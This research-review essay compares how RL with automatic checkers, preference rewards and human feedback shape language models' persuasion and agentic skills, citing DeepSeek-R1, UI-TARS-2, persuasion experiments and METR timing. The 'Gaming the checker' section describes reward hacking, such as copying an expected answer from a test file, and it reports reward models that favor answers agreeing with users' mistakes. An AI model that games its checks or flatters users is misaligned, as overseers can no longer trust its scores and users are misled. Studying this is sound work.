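The main reply is that reinforcement learning provides few bits, but they are the relevant ones. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post by someone who at first agreed with Ord, points out that reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a model in as few as ten training steps, which pretraining never does. The post also claims that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well, even though this supplies information at every token. It suggests that this is because most tokens in an attempt have little to do with whether it succeeds. Imitation makes the model learn all of them, whereas the reward concerns only success. The post describes its own reasoning as speculative.

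*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this. They trained a Qwen model with about 7.6 billion parameters on school-level math problems but let the training change only 13 numbers. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76 to 91 percent, while imitating worked solutions raised it to only 83 percent. So the few bits from the rewards were enough for a large improvement.

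The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Elsewhere the paper lists the same untrained model at 88.2 percent on the same test, a figure taken from earlier work, so some of the gain could come from details such as the expected answer format. But across six math tests, most of them harder, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, while training the whole model raised it to 55.2 percent. Morris and colleagues also mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. In that case, the training mostly brought out an ability the model already had.

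In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimates from OpenAI's published results that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from letting a model write 100 times as much when it answers. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data behind this estimate is thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

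The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that a few bits of information can move a model only a short way from where it started, which is why developers first train it on examples of agents' work. A model that almost never completes a long task gets almost no information from attempting it. Once it succeeds half the time, each attempt gives it seven times as much information as at a 2 percent success rate. Progress on long tasks should therefore be slow at first and speed up later, so a slow start doesn't mean that training can never reach them.

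### One score for a thousand steps

A single score also makes it hard to work out which actions caused the result, a problem known as credit assignment. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and fails because it misread a date at step 12. Identifying that step would take about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), and the result provides at most one. *STRIDE* (2026) notes more generally that attempts with quite different mistakes receive the same score, so the score cannot show where or why an attempt went wrong. In the simplest training methods, a failure makes all 1,000 steps less likely, including the 999 good ones.

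Training still works because mistakes and good steps separate over many attempts. A useful step appears more often in successes than in failures, so on average it gains. But this can take a great many attempts when successes are rare. Suppose that checking the date format doubles an agent's success rate from 2 to 4 percent. By a standard rule of thumb, a researcher who wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would need

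8 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.02² = 1,160 attempts

with the check, and another 1,160 without it. If the check raised success from 30 to 60 percent, 40 of each would be enough. Training doesn't have to establish the value of each step with this much confidence, but it works with equally noisy results.

A person grading a short text can point to the mistake. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, raters who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds per pair, only 9 percent longer than raters who just picked an answer. A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, which turned one comparison into an average of 10.4 training pairs. Written reasons take longer. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, asking for them lowered the expected pace from 90 pairs an hour to six, but ten minutes per explained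 judgment is still practical. A 500,000-token record of an agent's work would take about 25 hours just to read, so nobody could judge it the same way.

### Grading part of the work

Grading the intermediate steps of a long task helps only if the grader can tell whether an unfinished attempt is going well. *RAPID* (2025) cites DeepSeek's experience that this is hard to predict. For example, an agent that triggers an error message may be lost, or it may have just learned what it needed to know.

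Step-by-step grading is easier when a task divides into separate requirements. In *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation*, Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026) had agents book travel and do other jobs on real websites. If the task was to book a hotel in Paris from August 2 to 3, a model judge checked the city and each date separately. The researchers kept each attempt up to the point where it had met the most requirements and discarded the rest. If the agent had stopped early, they rewrote the task to ask only for what it had done.

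Of 150,000 attempts, about 16,000 succeeded completely, but about 65,000 had a usable beginning. Grading partial progress made about four times as many attempts usable for training. A 24-billion-parameter model trained on this data completed 29.9 percent of a set of difficult booking tasks, close to the 33.0 percent completed by OpenAI's Operator. It met 60.2 percent of the individual requirements, so it often got partway through a task without finishing it.

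The judges were language models and made mistakes, so Logeswaran and colleagues kept only the examples that two different judges accepted. Judges' mistakes matter most on the hardest tasks. Suppose a judge approves every success but also 5 percent of failures. If the agent succeeds in 20 of 1,000 attempts, the judge approves those 20 and 49 failures, so 71 percent of its approvals are wrong. If the agent succeeds in 500, fewer than 5 percent are wrong. Requiring approval from a second judge with the same error rate would reduce the 71 percent to 11 if the two judges' mistakes were unrelated, but that is unlikely when both are language models with similar training.

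Real judges can be worse than this. For example, Shapira and colleagues' reward models favored answers that agreed with a user's mistake on roughly a third of prompts. Training makes such flaws more harmful because it rewards the model each time it finds one. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that resistance to this kind of cheating is the most important quality of an environment, and that building a grader that withstands it takes many attempts.

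### Approval is cheap, but belief change is not

The comparison so far has used the cost of getting a rater's approval, but a rater can prefer an argument without believing it. A compromise is to ask raters to guess which argument would persuade someone else, which costs about as much as any other pairwise comparison. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), annotators read a person's opinion and two replies, one by a human and one by GPT-3.5, and chose the reply more likely to change the first person's view. This method measures what raters think is persuasive, which may differ from what changes people's minds.

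Measuring real belief change takes many people, because individual responses vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the argument. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points on the 100-point scale, and developers want to know whether a new version of a model is 2 points more persuasive than the old one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this, each version needs about

16 × (20 ÷ 2)² = 1,600 people

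Comparing two versions takes 3,200 conversations. At nine minutes each and $15 an hour, the pay comes to $7,200. Measuring either version's full effect also requires a control group. At the earlier prices, detecting a doubling in an agent's success rate from 2 to 4 percent would cost $19,000 to $32,000, but detecting a rise from 30 to 60 percent would cost only about $650 to $1,100. So measuring a small gain in persuasion may cost more or less than measuring a gain in autonomous work, depending mainly on how often the agent already succeeds.

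Cost therefore explains the uneven profile only if approval is a good enough substitute for persuasion. But a large developer could afford feedback on belief change. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations. At the same pay and length, that many conversations would cost about $127,000, roughly a quarter of the preference-data contract that Lambert describes.

### Practicing on simulated listeners

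Replacing the people with language models would make persuasion much cheaper to grade. Cheng and You (2025) tried this in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. The model argued for a claim, and a second Llama model, playing the listener, gave its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The persuader was rewarded according to how far that position moved. The design follows an economic theory called Bayesian persuasion, in which a speaker chooses what information to reveal and a rational listener updates their beliefs.

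After training on about 2,700 examples, the model moved the listener by 0.38 points over three rounds of argument, up from 0.21. With a single message, it had almost no effect before or after training. GPT-4o, without this training, moved the listener by 0.62 points in three rounds, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by 1.27. The researchers also tested the small model on listeners it had not trained with. The table gives the three-round results for one of their two training algorithms; the other gave similar results.

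| Simulated listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 1.34 | 1.67 |

The gains carried over to Mistral but hardly to Qwen, so the model had learned more than how to exploit one listener. Still, the choice of listener mattered far more than the training. The untrained model moved Mistral more than six times as far as it moved Llama. To predict the effect on people, a developer would have to know which of these listeners people resemble, if any.

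Cheng and You recruited 45 people only to read transcripts and judge whether the simulated listener had changed its position reasonably, so their study did not test whether the models could persuade people. There is some reason to expect the skill to transfer, because the models mostly relied on evidence, which also worked best on people in the *Levers* experiments. But Cheng and You cite earlier work in which models' ratings of how persuasive an argument was did not match human judgments well. And in the hidden version of the three-proposal game, o3 did far better against people than against a perfectly rational bot, so results with an artificial listener can be a poor guide to results with people.

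A direct test on people would be fairly cheap. The gain from training was 0.17 points on a scale from 1 to 7, equivalent to about 2.8 points on a 100-point scale. If all of it carried over to people, about 800 conversations with each version of the model would probably be enough to detect it, and paying the participants would cost around $3,600.

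## Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check

Each graded attempt at a long task uses a lot of resources, so it matters how much a model can learn from it. From late 2024, developers settled on a fairly simple method. The model attempts the same task several times, a program checks the results, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces this method to two projects from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3. The method became famous in January 2025 through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

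### Eight attempts at one task

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at each task, and each attempt earns a reward, r, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The algorithm then calculates each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group:

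advantage = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose an agent tries eight times to total the March sales in a file of invoices and gets the right figure twice. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The advantages are

each success: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73

each failure: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58

Training makes the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the six failures less likely. If the agent checked the date format in both successes but not in most of the failures, it will check it more often in future. Successes have a larger effect when they are rare. A single success in eight attempts has an advantage of +2.65, while each success has an advantage of +0.38 when seven of the eight succeed.

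GRPO keeps one lucky group of attempts from changing the model too much by limiting how far a single update can push a token's probability and by penalizing drift from an earlier version of the model, as preference optimization does. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO compares attempts with each other instead, which saves a lot of computation.

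### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The agent has done eight attempts' worth of work and learned nothing about how to succeed. The same happens when all eight succeed. For an agent that succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting a mixed group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 90 percent when p is 25 percent, but only 8 percent when p is 1 percent. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model can do some of the time. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM team, 2026) describes an open model with 7.4 billion parameters. The team removed problems that the model already solved often and replaced groups whose attempts all earned the same reward. In programming tasks, the team also gave credit for the fraction of tests passed, so two failing programs can earn different rewards.

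Another solution is a curriculum, which starts with easy tasks and makes them harder as the model improves. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes one that ByteDance's team used for browser games. The agent reasoned at greater length when it reached a new level, then more briefly as it mastered that level. In the game Free-the-key, its average score rose from zero to 0.70 after reinforcement learning, compared with 5.54 for people.

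A better starting model also helps, because it succeeds more often. DeepSeek's base model had 671 billion parameters and already solved 15.6 percent of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school competition. Guo and colleagues think its pretraining text included many examples of mathematical reasoning, which let it produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then select. Training on checkable tasks may have come late partly because it works poorly until pretraining has produced a model that sometimes succeeds. Such a model can probably already hold a good conversation.

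### From mathematics to computer screens

Mathematics was the natural place to start because a program can compare a final answer with the correct one almost instantly. Guo and colleagues first trained a model, R1-Zero, without worked solutions to imitate. They rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. Over 10,400 training steps, with 512 attempts in each, its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning also became much longer, and it began rechecking its work, often after writing "wait".

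DeepSeek-R1 went through more stages of training, and its scores before and after the first round of reinforcement learning show what that round added. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 57.5 to 63.5 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in software projects, it rose from 39.6 to 44.6 percent. Reinforcement learning could raise a mathematics score by 62 points, but Guo and colleagues explain that they did little of it on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate.

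By September 2025, ByteDance had extended the method to agents that use a screen, mouse and keyboard. The table shows scores from the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* before and after reinforcement learning. The first three rows are percentages of tasks completed, and the last is an average score, scaled so that human players score 100.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 83.7 | 88.2 |
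| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 64.6 | 73.3 |
| 15 browser games | 44.3 | 59.8 |

These gains are modest next to R1-Zero's, but the "before" model had already benefited indirectly from reinforcement learning, because ByteDance trained in cycles and each cycle's imitation data included good attempts by the previous cycle's agents. Scores also fell in three of the 15 games. PPO worked better than GRPO for these agents, so GRPO's group comparison is only one way to use a checker.

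The evidence is thinner for agents that type commands into a terminal. UI-TARS-2 completed 45.3 percent of the tasks on Terminal-Bench, but its team gives no score from before reinforcement learning. A year later, the ZGCM team still listed reinforcement learning inside real terminals and websites as future work, and its published scores come from a version trained by imitation.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

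Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this training makes models better at finding solutions they could already find and does not teach them new ones. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 percent of its attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After training, it solves A 90 percent of the time but never solves B:

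| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt but far worse with 256. Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts, one base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems in one mathematics set than its trained version. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's reasoning, improved results at every number of attempts, so the test could detect new abilities.

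One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was correct too, and by that standard reinforcement learning helped at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. They found sound reasoning for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very hard. Guessing therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole result, although the hand-checked sample was small.

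Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which parts of a response account for the improvement from reinforcement learning. In their experiment, reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models differed. This changed about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 percent on its own.

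These results partly support Yue and colleagues, because the base model seems able to do most of the reasoning when steered. But the steering came from tokens that the base model did not rank as most likely. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's most likely token at the same positions, they recovered much less of the improvement. Sampling more heavily from the solutions to which the base model already gave high probability brought no consistent gain on the AIME. In 256 attempts, the two models combined solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model alone. Reinforcement learning had therefore taught the model useful decisions but also made its attempts less varied than they needed to be.

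Most of this evidence comes from small models and short problems, and Yue and colleagues suggested that agents interacting with an environment might learn more. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* gives a hint of this, since its agents' choices often became more varied during training on screens and games. The agent improved at some games it could barely play at first, which the ByteDance team saw as a real gain in general ability. But progress in other games stopped early, which the team attributed to the limits of the starting model.

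### Why reliability can be enough

People who give an agent a day's work usually want it done on the first attempt. Making 256 attempts helps only if there is a way to tell which one succeeded, and some actions, such as emailing a customer, shouldn't be repeated. For long tasks, greater reliability can therefore be as useful as a new ability.

It can also be hard to distinguish from one. Suppose a job has 20 necessary steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Under the simple assumptions used earlier, in which steps are independent and the model can't repair mistakes, its chance of finishing depends on step accuracy as follows:

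| Step accuracy | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

The model could already do every step before training, which only made it more reliable at each one. Yet the untrained model would have about a 0.02 percent chance of finishing the job even once in 256 attempts, so finishing it would count as a new ability by Yue and colleagues' measure. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that models become able to produce long chains of reasoning by getting better at small tasks they could already do.

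*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard training gets no signal from problems just beyond a model's ability, although those are the ones that require new reasoning. If the agent first practices five-step jobs and gets each step right half the time, it will complete about 3 percent of them, which is enough to begin improving.

### Work without a checker

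Programs can't check the work in many jobs, so it matters whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to them. UI-TARS-2 is some good evidence that they can. Its screen-based training used mostly browser tasks, but of the three screen tests, it improved most on the one for phone apps. The ByteDance team also reports that training on general tasks helped agents. However, all of these skills involve working out what is on a screen and choosing the next action, so they have more in common than mathematics and, say, managing a client.

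Guo and colleagues had less success outside the areas they trained on. R1-Zero was limited at writing and answering open-ended questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. In DeepSeek-R1's development, the first round of reinforcement learning barely changed the model's score for following instructions, which rose from 71.7 to 72.0 percent.

Developers can also replace the program with a model that judges whether the agent has completed the task. ByteDance did this for general web tasks, using UI-TARS-2 itself as the judge. It read the record of each attempt and the last five screenshots, then scored the result. On 300 human-labelled attempts, it achieved 83.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed successes and false approvals. It approved failed attempts fairly often, but training with it still worked. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* suggests this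 is because a failed attempt can contain many correct steps, so rewarding it by mistake does some good.

That is encouraging for office work, where a judge can often see whether a form was submitted or a meeting is on the calendar. Judging whether a business plan is good is much harder, and seeing the last five screenshots wouldn't help the judge much.

### Gaming the checker

A model can also earn a reward without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. Suppose one of the eight agents adds up the sales correctly, and another finds the expected total in a test file and copies it. Both earn a reward of 1 and get an advantage of +1.73, so training makes both methods more likely. If copying works more often than adding, it will appear in more of the successful attempts and may eventually replace adding.

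Tricks that pass the checker without doing the task would inflate measured competence most on long tasks, where honest success is rare. A judge's mistakes matter most on long tasks for the same reason. A benchmark that uses the same kind of checker as training could reward the same tricks, so an agent's score might rise faster than its usefulness. Comparing the score with a person's inspection of the finished work would reveal the difference.

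The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. The ByteDance team inspected the rewards by hand and found no substantial signs of reward hacking, perhaps because it is fairly clear whether an agent has completed a task on a website. But the team did this inspection itself and covered only one system, and an agent that can edit files and run code has more ways to cheat than one that clicks buttons.

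According to Guo and colleagues, reward models that imitate human preferences are easier to fool than programs that check answers. They did not use such reward models for reasoning tasks because large-scale training exploited weaknesses in them. In the last round of training, they used preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, since using them for longer seemed to lead to reward hacking. R1-Zero trained against its checker for 10,400 steps. At least in DeepSeek's experience, a reliable checker can support far more training than a model of human preferences. Once developers have enough environments with reliable checkers, reinforcement learning may favor autonomous competence over skills that depend on pleasing people.

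### What happens to persuasion?

It is unclear whether anyone has directly tested how training on checkable tasks affects persuasion. The closest available evidence comes from two tests in *DeepSeek-R1* in which another language model judges which model's answers are better. The next table shows how the model's scores changed in two separate rounds of reinforcement learning. The first round focused on reasoning, and the second combined reasoning tasks with preference rewards.

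| Test | Reasoning round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 39.6 → 44.6 | 45.6 → 49.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference) | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (preference) | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

Reasoning training greatly improved mathematics but had little overall effect on the two preference scores, raising one and lowering the other. The last round mainly raised the preference scores and had little effect on mathematics. Each kind of reward mostly improved what it measured, which fits the idea that training signals shape a model's mix of skills. Some of the gain on Arena-Hard may come from practice, because Guo and colleagues used that test's prompt format to collect judgments for their reward model.

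These scores can't establish whether this kind of training makes models more persuasive, because a preferred answer isn't necessarily a persuasive one. Longer reasoning might help a model find a fact that answers an objection, or it might make the model more cautious about what it claims. In Cheng and You's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 moved a simulated listener about twice as far as GPT-4o did, but the two models differ in much more than this kind of training.

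The comparison suggested for preference training would work here too, using versions of an open model from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Researchers would also count the factual claims each version made. Olmo 3 would suit this well because the version from just before that stage is public.

### Agents still need general language training

The ZGCM team's results suggest that the two skills are related. The team reports that fine-tuning on agent data alone made the model worse at interacting with its tools and environment, and concludes that agents depend on general skills such as reasoning in steps and following exact instructions. In the final mixture, only 3.5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were records of agents at work.

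This finding concerns imitation, so it may not apply to reinforcement learning. The team also doesn't say how large the decline was, and its comparison is narrower than its conclusion. One version of the model trained on general data first and agent data afterwards, while the other trained on both together and did better. The first version may have done worse because it forgot some of what it had learned earlier.

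An agent needs language to understand a request, read error messages and notice when a colleague's reply changes the job. A model can use those abilities in conversation as soon as it has them, but to work alone it also needs practice with tools and feedback on finished tasks. We would therefore expect conversation to improve before autonomous work, even if developers cared equally about both.

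## Which people the models are compared with

How strong a model looks at each skill also depends on the people it is compared with. Until 2025, researchers usually compared persuasive models with crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, and compared agents with skilled professionals. A model with middling ability at both skills could look strong at persuasion and weak at autonomous work, whatever its training. There were exceptions, such as a 2021 debating system that Hackenburg and colleagues mention in their 2026 study of expert persuaders. It faced professional debaters and could not match them.

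### Crowd workers with a bonus

Liu and colleagues (sometimes cited under the name of a co-author, Philipp Schoenegger) point out that a model looks better than it is when compared with people who have no reason to try hard. They recruited 1,242 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and made 354 of them persuaders. The rest took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each, either alone or while chatting with a persuader, who was a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned a bonus when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for, and quiz takers earned one for being right.

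The table shows how often quiz takers chose the persuader's answer, in percent.

| The persuader argued for | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6 | 85.1 |
| The wrong answer | 45.7 | 35.4 |
| Both together | 67.5 | 59.9 |

These figures include quiz takers who would have chosen the same answer anyway. If someone who would get 70 percent of the questions right alone ignores the persuader, they will still agree with it 70 percent of the time when it argues for the right answer and 30 percent of the time when it argues for the wrong one. That averages 50 percent, regardless of how hard the quiz is. Claude scored 17.5 points above 50 percent and people scored 9.9 points above it, so Claude had about 1.8 times as much influence.

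A bonus makes people try harder but doesn't give them more knowledge of the topic. Liu and colleagues barred participants from searching the web, so a person arguing about an unfamiliar piece of trivia had to rely on memory, while Claude had been trained on a large part of the internet. The study therefore compared a well-informed model with motivated amateurs, which is a fairer test than earlier ones but still an easy one for the model. Claude's influence declined over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not.

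### Stronger and stronger opponents

Hackenburg and colleagues first compared models with the same kind of opponent, then looked for better ones. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. Three were about ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. Nobody told the listeners whether they were chatting with a person or a model.

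The first group of persuaders was 132 crowd workers, who were paid £12 an hour plus £10 for the top tenth, as in the study by Liu and colleagues. To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 crowd workers and invited roughly the best tenth back. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions that every group would argue for and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The best persuaders in each group except the first could win up to £1,000.

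Later, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practiced against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and could check what the AI would have written at any point. The last group was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers and received £140 an hour.

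The next table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with the neutral-chat control group. The last column shows how much further the AI models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

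The models had an effect of about 13 points in every comparison, so their lead varied almost entirely because of the people they were compared with. Replacing random crowd workers with elite debaters reduced the lead by 44 percent. The models were 2.7 times as persuasive as the crowd workers and about 1.6 times as persuasive as the debaters. Studies that used crowd workers therefore overstated the models' lead over good human persuaders, but correctly found that the models were ahead.

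The tournament's winners moved opinions 2.5 points further than random crowd workers, and debaters with an average of nine years' experience moved them only 1.1 points further than the winners did. The canvassers did slightly worse than the winners, perhaps because they were used to talking to people in person. Coaching led the debaters to write 19 percent more words per message and make 54 percent more factual claims. It improved their persuasiveness by an estimated 1.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

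Group averages could hide a few people who were better than the models, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately. The best was a coached debater at 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI average. Because each person held only a modest number of conversations, the method pulls individual estimates toward the group average, which can hide exceptional talent. But even without that adjustment, only 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, while about 16 would be expected by chance if everyone were exactly as good as the models. All of these persuaders were strangers to their listeners, though, and a friend or a trusted doctor might do better.

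### Which models, and what lasted

The AI results combine six models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. All had instructions to persuade by giving information, the strategy that had worked best in the *Levers* study. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the best. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, ranks the two Claude models first, followed by those from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, but his ranking agrees with the researchers about the top model. On average, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

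In September 2026, the researchers invited the listeners to answer the same questions again. The median delay was ten months for the experiments with laypeople and debaters and five months for the one with canvassers. By then the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points and that of the human conversations from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 to 1.5 points. About 15 percent of the AI effect and 5 percent of the human effect remained, though percentages of such small remainders are not very reliable. The researchers had not preregistered this survey.

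The decay is much larger than the *Levers* study suggested, since GPT-4o had kept more than a third of its effect after one month. It also matters for the comparison with agents, because most of a persuader's effect has disappeared after ten months, while a program that an agent finished correctly will usually still work.

### Asking for money

The fourth experiment measured behavior instead of opinions. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a fundraising firm that raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation of about ten minutes, listeners could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The model was instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

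The first version of the paper, from June 2026, had the broader title *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and reported that the model raised 10.8 pence more per listener than the canvassers. The current version puts the difference at 14.7 pence and describes the model as more than three times as effective.

The absolute difference is more informative than the ratio. In the first version, the canvassers raised 6.4 pence more than a neutral conversation did, with a 95 percent interval from 0.0 to 12.8, so the ratio is very unstable because it divides by a number that could be close to zero. The stakes were also low, because people were giving away a £1 bonus they had just received. When the researchers offered listeners another £1 a median of 4.5 months later, they detected no remaining effect on donations.

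### A model at human speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply, and their replies averaged 54 words. The models answered almost immediately, with an average of 294 words. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to write messages of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them.

The models did not follow instructions about length very closely, so the researchers corrected the target every day. If E is the average length they wanted, M the model's average so far and p the share of conversations already finished, the next target was

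target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

For example, if the model had averaged 60 words halfway through the experiment, the new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words. Writing 42 words per message for the second half would bring the overall average down to 51.

The slower AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The models may have lost their lead because they were limited to about as many words as the debaters. Multiplying the average number of turns by the average message length gives roughly 290 words per conversation for the coached debaters, 330 for the slower AI, and 1,900 for the unrestricted AI.

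Factual claims fell with the word count, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Listeners also rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, but they found it more like a person. Across all the groups of humans and models in the first two experiments, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. But the slower AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, who made about five, and was no more persuasive. So each of the debaters' claims was probably more persuasive, or the debaters also persuaded people in other ways.

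A tie with coached debaters is still impressive. The slower AI moved opinions about five points further than random crowd workers did, although the two were tested in different experiments. Speed and length therefore accounted for about four points of the models' advantage over ordinary people, and roughly five points came from something else, such as knowledge or skill in choosing arguments. Those five points are better evidence of what training does, because training may teach a model what to put in a 300-word reply, but the model can send that reply within a second mainly because of its hardware and software.

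The researchers changed length and delay together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The website may also have slowed the human persuaders. It blocked copying and pasting, to keep out text written by AI, and prevented them from typing while they waited for an answer. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs could send much more information than the debaters did. Someone talking on the phone could too, since 54 words in 95 seconds is 34 words a minute, far slower than ordinary speech. The unrestricted comparison is right for a campaign choosing between a chatbot and volunteers who type, but the gap might be much smaller in a different medium.

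### How METR times people

Research on agents usually uses people more to measure the tasks than to compete with the models. The tasks that METR used for its time horizons took people between one second and 16 hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits each model's success curve to these times. Errors in the times therefore carry over to the horizon.

METR gets the times from people it calls baseliners, skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally work with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to be as quick as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in four hours and another in nine, the task counts as

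√(4 × 9) = 6 hours

If a third person gives up after ten hours, that attempt doesn't count.

This procedure can overestimate or underestimate how long a task takes. METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert, because baseliners know less about the task than someone who does similar work every day. But leaving out failures makes the times too short, since the third person's attempt suggests that the task can take more than ten hours. METR has defended this choice by saying that baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. It has also acknowledged that top engineers would be faster than its baseliners, and that other reasonable conventions could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

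Measured human times are scarcest for long tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On the shortest tasks, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded, but on the two longer sets only 286 of 558 did. The researchers estimated the length of 21 of their 169 tasks because they had no human times for them. If only a fifth of attempts at a 12-hour task succeed, close to the rate Ord reported, METR would need five attempts on average to get one time, or up to 60 hours of skilled work. There are also few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* argues that just 14 tasks dominated discussion of AI progress in 2025, and that developers could improve their models' results by training on the same topics, even unintentionally.

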